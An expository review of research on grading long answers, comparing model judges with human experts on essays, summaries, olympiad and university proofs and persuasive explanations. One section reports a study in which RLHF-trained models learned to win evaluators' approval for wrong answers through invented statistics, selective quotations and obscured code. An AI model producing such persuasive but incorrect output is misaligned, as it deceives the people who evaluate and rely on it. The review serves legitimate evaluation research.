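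One question was about a company director's authority to bind the company. The candidate reached the right conclusions but relied on a general rule and never cited the good-faith exception that is decisive in the reference answer. The examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

The regulation allows scores this far apart. An essay with the right conclusion gets 0–1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good, but the regulation doesn't specify which category applies when a decisive provision is missing. All three models mentioned the missing provision in their explanations, but they put the omission in a different category from any of the examiners.

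The examiners' scores average 5.33, so a judge that gives 5.5 looks almost perfect when researchers compare it with that average. Averaging several experts' scores removes random slips, but here it produces a number far from any score an examiner gave.

Two other essays had the same omission, and the strict examiner gave them 1 and 2 while the other examiners gave between 6 and 7. Across the three essays, 22 of the 26 model judges averaged at least 5, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues say the 22 judges share the majority's reading. This overstates the agreement for judges that put the essays in the "acceptable" category, but no model consistently graded like the strict examiner.

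An evaluator who picks the judge model that agrees best with a panel of experts will reject a model that grades as the minority does, even if the rules permit the minority's view. The chosen judge will then never flag what the minority objected to.

The three leading models also agreed with each other more than the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several graders and numerical scores, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. On the ten answers to the other two questions, however, it was 0.75 for both groups. The overall difference is due to how one examiner read one gap in the regulation, so it doesn't show that models are more consistent graders in general. With 15 answers, the study is also too small to establish how often such gaps occur.

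### Agreeing on a verdict but not on the errors

Two graders may both fail an answer for different reasons. Researchers can ask graders to mark the passages that contain errors, to see whether they notice the same faults. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) did this in *Real-World Summarization* with short hotel summaries that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Two crowd workers checked each of 496 summaries for statements that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify from the description.

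The researchers measured the overlap with an F1 score, which combines the shares of each worker's marks that match the other's and equals 1 if the marks match completely. When any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match, F1 was 0.28 for summaries of shorter descriptions and 0.34 for summaries of longer ones. When a match also required the same type of error, F1 fell to 0.11 and 0.20, respectively.

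Carelessness accounts for part of this. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, and in-house specialists who reviewed 60 marked passages found no real error in 32 of them. Trained experts would probably overlap more. GPT-4o was no better as a substitute. It marked about 1.5 to 2 times as many passages as the workers did, and its overlap with the workers was between 0.19 and 0.29.

The summaries are far shorter than the outputs in LongJudgeBench. A longer answer gives graders more places to find fault, so a shared verdict of "incorrect" is even weaker evidence that both graders saw the same error. One may have found a contradiction that the other missed.

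### Why a judge needs the right answer

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the correct answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this step matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark of chatbot conversations. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. A response with any mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

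Five of the six models then acted as judges. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the experts.

| GPT-4o's task, and its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct response of two; own answer right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
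| Choose the correct response of two; own answer wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Mark a single response; own answer right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mark a single response; own answer wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's reference answer, agreement was far lower on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. A judge that solves a problem incorrectly tends to fail correct responses and pass those that contain the same mistake. Giving the judge its own wrong answer as the reference reinforces the error.

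The drop occurred mainly because the judge lacked the right answer. An expert's reference answer raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 when GPT-4o compared two responses, and from 0.16 to 0.81 when it graded one. Questions that a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder to grade, but the questions were the same with and without the reference, so difficulty was not the main cause.

Expert references improved all five judges, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one. All five models are now old. Newer ones can answer more of these questions unaided, but evaluators often want to grade questions at the limit of what models can do, where judges without references are likely to struggle again.

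Experts don't have to write the references themselves. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had altered to make it wrong, so a wrong reference can be worse than none. Such errors occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote references with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning for 15 of the 40 MT-Bench questions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least verify model-written references before using them.

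### Judges that override the reference

A correct reference only helps if the judge applies it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when the reference conflicts with the answer the judge would give. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. They then told judges to grade one-sentence answers by the reference supplied. Half of the answers matched that reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

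GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the original reference answer was replaced with a randomly chosen one of the same type, such as another person's name. With plausible wrong references, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Across the judges, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the new reference, which judges often rejected anyway. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was a judge's own wrong answer. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but often didn't when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training.

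A firmer instruction in the prompt to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on science questions with random references from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Prompting it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, apparently because it then relied more on its own knowledge.

Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of model judges, but their results suggest that newer models largely avoid it. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every dataset. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on science questions with random references, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The answers were only a sentence long, so the results don't show whether these models would follow a reference as closely when grading several paragraphs.

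When a reference is wrong, a judge that overrides it can protect the evaluation from the mistake. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify an altered reference as wrong and grade the response correctly. Overriding does harm when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, for example because a fact has changed since the model was trained. An evaluator can't tell from the verdict alone which has happened, but can look for overrides by asking the judge to report any conflict with the reference separately from its verdict.

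### What a single agreement figure hides

Even near-perfect agreement can be uninformative. In *MARCH*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) had annotators decide, for 60 ambiguous questions, whether a generated "long answer" contained both of the short answers it was supposed to combine. The annotators agreed 98.9% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two graders, was −0.006, so they agreed about as often as chance would predict. The graders were all people and the answers average only 35 tokens, but the same arithmetic applies to model judges and longer answers.

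The two figures are compatible because almost every verdict was "yes". The paper describes five annotators, but three would produce exactly these numbers if only one of their 180 verdicts on 60 answers was "no". All three would agree on 59 answers, and one of the three pairs of annotators would agree on the last. Observed agreement would be (59 + 1/3) / 60, or 0.98889. Agreement expected by chance would be (179/180)² + (1/180)², or 0.98895. Kappa is just under zero because observed agreement is slightly below chance agreement.

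Park and colleagues correctly explain that the low kappa does not reflect real disagreement. But the 98.9% doesn't show that the annotators could recognise a bad answer, because they saw hardly any. The paper's main text gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same check, and readers can't reconcile the two kappas without the counts of each verdict.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a judge with experts. If the experts fail only five of 100 long answers, all for contradicting themselves, a judge that passes everything has 95% agreement and a kappa of zero. The kappa shows that agreement is no better than chance, but not that the judge missed every contradiction. The two error rates are more useful because they show that the judge wrongly passed all of the bad answers and wrongly failed none of the good ones. Evaluators also need these rates to correct a judge's overall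 score. Five bad answers are too few to estimate the rate of wrong passes precisely, so a study of missed contradictions needs a sample with many contradictory answers.

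## Mathematical proofs graded by experts and by models

A mathematical proof is a long free-text answer, but experts can usually settle whether it is right. If two mathematicians disagree, they can check whether the disputed step follows. Proofs are therefore a more reliable test of model judges than research reports or essays.

Proofs are also unforgiving, since one false step can void everything that rests on it. A well-known example starts with two equal numbers a and b, neither of them zero, and derives six equations:

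1. a² = ab
2. a² − b² = ab − b²
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
4. a + b = b
5. 2b = b
6. 2 = 1

The fourth equation comes from dividing both sides by a − b, which is zero. Every other step follows from the one before, and the invalid step looks like the rest. Here the absurd result shows the reader that something is wrong. But a chatbot that has to prove a true theorem will end with a true statement whether or not its proof works, so a grader has to check the steps.

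### Hand grading in "Proof or Bluff?"

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote four solutions to each problem, for a total of 264.

All four graders had been on a national olympiad team or in the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three of the previous year's problems. The olympiad publishes no official solutions or marking schemes, so the researchers wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem, drawing on forum solutions that the graders had verified. Two graders marked each solution independently, gave partial credit, wrote down their reasons and recorded the first error they found. They did not know which model had written each solution, although the work of five models added late was not fully anonymous.

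The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so their confidence did not help the graders.

Petrov and colleagues then had three models grade the same work, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. The table shows the average totals for four of the eleven models.

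| Model that wrote the solutions | Human graders | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

The largest inflation, by a factor of almost 22, was in o3-mini's grades for its own solutions, which is possible only because their true score was close to zero. For the best model, o3-mini's total was about one and a half times the human graders' total. It also ranked the models in the wrong order, putting QwQ first when the human graders put it near the bottom.

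The judge, o3-mini, gave Flash-Thinking and another model, Grok 3, lower grades than the rest. Petrov and colleagues guess that these two models confused the judge by offering several solutions at once or presenting them chaotically. They did not test this, and QwQ's result counts against it, because they describe QwQ's solutions as often chaotic too, yet it got the highest grade of all. Even if the guess is right, o3-mini still gave Flash-Thinking almost six times the score that human graders gave it.

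o4-mini's grades were closer to the human graders' but favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI. On average, it gave OpenAI's four models 8.5 points more than the human graders did, and the other seven models 2.8 points more. Style may be part of the reason, because the human graders found that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clearly.

Models soon did far better on olympiad problems. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, only months after the problems Petrov and colleagues used. As models improve, lenient grading becomes harder to notice because fewer proofs deserve to fail.

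### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) graded proofs by hand on a much larger scale. In four weeks, 13 people with olympiad experience marked 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. The graders judged 43% of the proofs correct.

The graders marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short reason. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five of seven points in a competition, so it could contain a small, easily fixed slip or leave out an easy special case. It was marked incorrect if a step labelled trivial was not obvious, or if it skipped long stretches of algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that a grader could not quickly find online.

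One of the errors they collected is a self-contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly wrote that triangle PBD is isosceles with base BD, which makes the angles at B and D equal, and that the angle at B is 2γ. In the next line it treated the angles at P and D as equal and gave each as 90° − γ. The angle at D can be both 2γ and 90° − γ only if γ is 30°. The two statements are next to each other, but a reader has to picture the triangle to see that they conflict.

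Graders could decline a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, and they could mark a verdict as uncertain. They marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain, which probably understates how many verdicts were open to doubt. Every proof in the corpus has a verdict, so the figure excludes any that nobody was willing to grade. Two people independently graded about 10% of the proofs and disagreed on 9.6% of these. Most disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error and so had no reason to feel uncertain.

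Dekoninck and colleagues use this disagreement to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to the observed agreement rate of 0.904 gives a p of about 5%. If graders tend to overlook the same subtle errors, they will agree on wrong verdicts more often than this formula assumes, and the true error rate is higher.

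After several hundred proofs had been graded, the researchers began showing the graders a summary by o4-mini beside each proof. It listed up to four possible problems, such as logical gaps or missing steps, but did not include a verdict. The graders reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. Because the summaries could lead graders to judge proofs as o4-mini did, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the graders' before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

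The check doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers added harder problems during the project whenever models did too well, which could have lowered agreement and hidden a rise caused by bias. The result also fits poorly with the graders' reports. If o4-mini's lists helped them find errors they would have missed, their agreement with o4-mini should have risen a little. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a better test. The researchers did withhold the summaries in experiments where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, because a shared bias would have done the most harm there.

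### Model judges on the same proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested model judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4.1 agreed on 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have reached by marking every proof incorrect.

The researchers describe the best judges as performing at human level, because two human graders agree on 90.4% of proofs. The arithmetic supports this. If 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, a flawless judge would agree with them 95% of the time. A judge whose mistakes are independent of the humans' would reach 90.8% agreement with an error rate just under 5%, about the same as theirs. But the 292 proofs came mostly from high-school competitions. On 560 proofs from an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's agreement when grading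 each proof once fell to 83.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

Three of the four models that graded one another's proofs were least accurate when grading their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly and 79.4% of its own. A model that makes a mistake when writing a proof apparently tends to miss it when grading.

Giving the model judges a reference solution hardly helped them grade proofs. GPT-5's agreement fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, and the largest gain among the eight judges was 4.7 percentage points. In LongJudgeBench, by contrast, references greatly improved the grading of final answers. This is probably because a judge can check a final answer directly against the reference, whereas a reference proof shows only one valid approach and doesn't show where a proof that takes a different approach goes wrong.

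### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. Two readers usually shared that time, and a third settled disagreements. The experts scored proofs from 0 to 1 and passed those with at least 0.9, which allows only minor gaps in the exposition.

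The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven model judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro with 74.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. A judge can come close to the experts' pass rate and still misgrade many proofs, because wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore also report how many of the proofs failed by the experts each judge passed. The remaining figures in the table follow from this number and the pass rate.

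| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Wrong verdicts overall | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12% | 21% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 18% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 26% | 0.28 |

GPT-5.2 Pro is the better judge, although DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closer to the experts'. DeepSeek-V3 fails more sound proofs, and in the pass rate these errors cancel out more of the flawed proofs it passes. Even GPT-5.2 Pro passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts failed. Some of these were probably nearly correct, since many proofs in analysis scored 0.75 for a sound structure with a subtle but fatal gap.

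The judges' leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a standard calculation, whereas these models mark proofs down for omitting them. This is plausible, because the experts' rubric lets a proof leave out steps that a specialist would find trivial. Lowering all of DeepSeek-V3's scores to correct its overall leniency would push its complex analysis grades further below the experts'.

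Stricter instructions had little effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's grading. The researchers gave it a second rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The experts had graded by the first rubric, so a judge that enforced the second would probably have differed more from their scores.

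### Three failures in grading a flawed argument

A judge can overrate a flawed proof because it misses the error, sees the error but does not lower the grade enough, or does not recognize how the error affects later steps.

If the proof that 2 = 1 is worth six points, one for each equation, it deserves three at most. The fourth equation relies on division by zero, and the last two depend on the fourth. A grader who misses the division by zero, or excuses it as a slip, gives six. A grader who takes off a point for the fourth equation but accepts the last two, because each follows from the line before, gives five.

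The judge's explanation may show which failure occurred, but the grade alone doesn't. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such explanations for 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. Four model judges scored the answers using a reference solution and a rubric. Depending on the judge, 26% to 49% of the scores were at least two points from the expert's. A second expert regraded 50 answers and never differed from the first by that much.

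In one case, a student had to find when a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first three terms, and later left out a term when adding up a series. Gemini 3 Pro identified both errors but deducted too little for them, taking off one point for the missing general proof and three for the second part. It gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

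Another student simplified a trigonometric function to 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error. It also identified that the student's final inequality matched the correct one only by coincidence, because the two functions have the same minimum on the relevant interval. It still gave most of the points for the later steps, on the grounds that their logic remained valid. It awarded 11 out of 14, and the expert awarded 2.

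Many examinations allow credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake, so the second case is partly a dispute about marking policy. Mao and colleagues conclude from the two cases that the judge's weakness lay more in scoring than in finding errors. That is true of these cases, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't show how common each failure is. The researchers also sorted Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements into categories. The category for gaps in logic, with 20 cases, is meant for gaps the judge overlooked, yet it includes the sequence problem, in which the judge identified the gaps.

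Judges' error rates on student answers are also higher than those to expect when they grade chatbots. When the same judges scored 224 model-written answers to the same problems, 12.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by at least two points, compared with 28.7% for the students' answers.

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in proofs, which makes it easier to tell whether a judge has found them. They took correct solutions to the same six olympiad problems that Petrov and colleagues had used and produced 48 flawed versions, each with errors matched to particular deductions in the marking scheme. An error in a basic step usually loses points under later criteria too, so a judge that scores each criterion in isolation will give too many points.

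One of these proofs contained an off-by-one mistake that blocked an induction argument, and the human grade was 5 out of 7. The judge gave the proof 7 every time. In one of its explanations, it mentioned the mistake but dismissed it as "a minor typographical error". A grader who saw only the scores would conclude that the judge had missed the mistake.

What an evaluator should do depends on how the judge model fails. If it doesn't detect errors, the evaluator needs a more capable model or a closer human reading. If it detects errors but grades them too leniently, a person can still use its explanations to set the grade. If it overlooks how an error affects the rest of the proof, the marking scheme can state which later points depend on which steps.

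### Voting does not cure leniency

Evaluators often have a judge grade an answer several times and take the most frequent grade. This removes random slips but not a consistent bias. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement on the 48 proofs with quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa for numerical grades that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Two experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

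The table shows the results for four judges that had the reference solution and marking scheme. Each cell gives the kappa and, in brackets, the average number of points by which the judge's grade exceeded the human one.

| Judge | One grading | Majority of 16 gradings | Arguing for every grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 (+1.35) | 0.45 (+1.38) | 0.63 (+0.34) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 (+2.24) | 0.28 (+2.15) | 0.35 (+0.20) |
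| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 (+1.73) | 0.30 (+1.81) | 0.57 (−0.98) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 (−0.69) | 0.64 (−0.62) | 0.66 (−0.60) |

Voting across 16 gradings left the bias almost unchanged. The test put voting at a disadvantage because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so the 16 gradings contained little more information than one. But more varied gradings would not help either if most of them were too generous.

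The last column shows a method that Ospanov and colleagues developed. The model writes the best defence it can of each grade from 0 to 7 and rates how well each defence holds up in separate calls, making more of these calls for the grades that look most promising. The method greatly reduced the bias of the three lenient judges, though Qwen3.5-27B became too strict. Part of the effect comes from a rule that ties go to the lower grade. For the proof with the off-by-one mistake, the model rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally highly, so it gave the correct grade of 5 only because of this rule.

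Asking a judge to check its work more carefully can make its scores less accurate. When Mao and colleagues added a separate verification phase to Gemini 3 Pro's instructions, the share of scores at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

### One overall judge or five specialised ones

The judges described so far give each proof one overall grade. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, divided the grading among five judges. They turned inequality proofs into questions with a checkable answer, such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. One judge checks the final answer, which is 2 in this example. The other four each check the steps for one kind of fault: generalising from a few examples, gaps in the logic, unjustified numerical approximation, or errors in calculation. A solution passes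 only if all five judges pass it.

This design rules out two of the three failures. Any fault that a judge reports fails the whole solution, so no judge can report an error and then excuse it in the grade, or give credit for the steps that follow. A judge can still miss an error, though each has only one kind to look for. One drawback is that the method gives no partial credit. It may also miss errors outside the four categories, and no judge is specifically assigned to compare statements for contradictions.

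The five judges, each with a separate task, had an average F1 score of 0.93 on solutions that people had labelled. This average does not measure the accuracy of their combined verdict. The final-answer judge scored 1.00, but the judge for calculation errors scored only 0.80, with an accuracy of 0.71. Because a single false alarm fails a solution, the weakest judge affects the combined verdict more than it affects the average. If the judges' accuracies applied equally to sound solutions and their mistakes were independent, a sound solution would pass all five with a probability of 1.00 × 0.91 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.71, or about 60%.

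Models can also write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where software checks every step, so nobody has to read a proof to know that it is valid. Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because a valid proof of a different statement will also pass.

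## Experiments that make an answer longer or more persuasive without making it more correct

Some of the proofs in the last section may have earned higher grades because they were clearly written, but they also differed in content, so their grades don't show whether the writing made a difference. Researchers can test this by holding correctness fixed and changing only an answer's length, wording or layout. In the pool example, "No, it takes 24 hours" is just as correct as a page that reaches the same conclusion and adds advice about the drain valve. If graders give the page a higher mark for correctness, its length or style must be the reason.

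Experiments with people also need to include wrong answers, because an explanation that raises readers' confidence in right and wrong answers alike is persuasive but not useful. A useful explanation makes readers more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people how likely it was that a chatbot's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short-answer trivia. The chatbot's answer to a given question was always the same, but its explanation came in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) with three lengths (a single sentence, a short explanation or a long one). The single sentence had a median of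 9 words and gave no reasons. Depending on the model, the median was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference.

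The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the chance that a participant was more confident in the right one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. Guessing would give 0.5. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with values from 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

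The experiment probably made the task harder than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so "I am sure" often introduced a wrong answer. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants also knew little about the academic subjects, and experts might get more out of a long explanation. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants overruled the model in 18% of their responses. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model had been right in 39%.

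### Training a model to win approval

Training can also make a model more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. If people tend to approve of mistakes when they are convincing, this process may teach the model to write them that way.

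*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make answers more persuasive without making them more correct. It used two models of 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. One model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, which they could test on cases of their own. For each task, the evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which.

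The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either people's verdicts on similar arguments or the preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human verdicts on programs, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The programming result therefore depends on a stand-in for human approval during training, though people judged the final programs.

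| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so correctness is the same in both cases. In the first row, the evaluators' final error rate on a choice between two answers was 58.5%, worse than chance.

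The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). But between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the experiment, made more errors judging answers written after training. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models got more questions right and misled people much less when they were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the evaluators' extra errors.

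Before training, the reading model often argued inconsistently for wrong answers. In one case it started by defending one option and finished by defending the other, and the evaluators noticed. After training, it argued more consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Training removed many of the contradictions that had helped readers spot bad answers, but it didn't correct the answers. A grader who relies on contradictions to find errors will miss more errors in a fluent model's answers.

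After training, the programming model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the version written before training.

Because of the time limits, the experiment is good evidence about hurried evaluators but weak evidence about a careful grader who has an hour. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. Evaluators with three minutes could not read it all, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever parts of the passage they could find. Wen and colleagues also did not compare evaluators of different ability.

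It is also unclear whether the result applies to larger models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its arguments for the remaining ones may be more convincing. Testing this would require repeating the comparison of answers from before and after training with a current model and evaluators who have time to check its answers.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, and compared kinds of explanation instead of stages of training. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

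There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, and arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
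| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting explanations persuade people without informing them, but their own figures don't fit this well. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, as an informative explanation should. Only the supporting explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points. People who saw no explanation had the highest "false trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

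The differences in the last column could also be due to chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% is only about one and a half times its standard error. Arguments for and against an answer may well help readers, but the study is too small to show that they do.

People's ratings of the full reasoning give better evidence of persuasion. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and their verdicts were right more often (66.7% against 55.8%). This comparison was not controlled, because the less convincing reasoning could also have been wrong more often.

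Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed how people graded ordinary chatbot answers, but did not hold correctness fixed. Three evaluators, all members of the research team, graded four chatbots' responses to 23 prompts over three rounds. They tended to treat long, dense answers and large numbers of references as signs of quality, often without checking whether the references were relevant. They sometimes marked down complete answers for being too brief. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and another chatbot wrote 386. The researchers judged that Gemini's extra text and references gave an illusion of validity that the evaluators did not always notice.

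The evaluators were inconsistent about this and sometimes gave low marks to answers with credible references. Oliveira and colleagues did not compare matched versions of the same answer, so their study cannot show how much of a high mark was for length and how much was for useful content. It is best read as a description of how graders can go wrong, including by overlooking contradictions in dense text, rather than a measurement of how often they do.

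### Verbosity bias and length-controlled scoring

Researchers had reported verbosity bias in model judges by 2023. Norman and colleagues cite work from that period that attributed 20–40% of the variation in verdicts to effects such as style and length. This was a problem for leaderboards that score a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline model, because a developer could raise the score by making the model write more.

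In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for AlpacaEval, one of these leaderboards. Their length-controlled win rate uses a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the probability of a win. In simplified form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = q + φ · tanh(d / s) + h

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, and q is the overall difference between the two models. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is its standard deviation over all questions. The tanh function levels off for large values, so a few extremely long answers can't dominate the result. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdict, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the question. After fitting the regression, evaluators set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities to estimate how often the model would win if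 its answers were as long as the baseline's.

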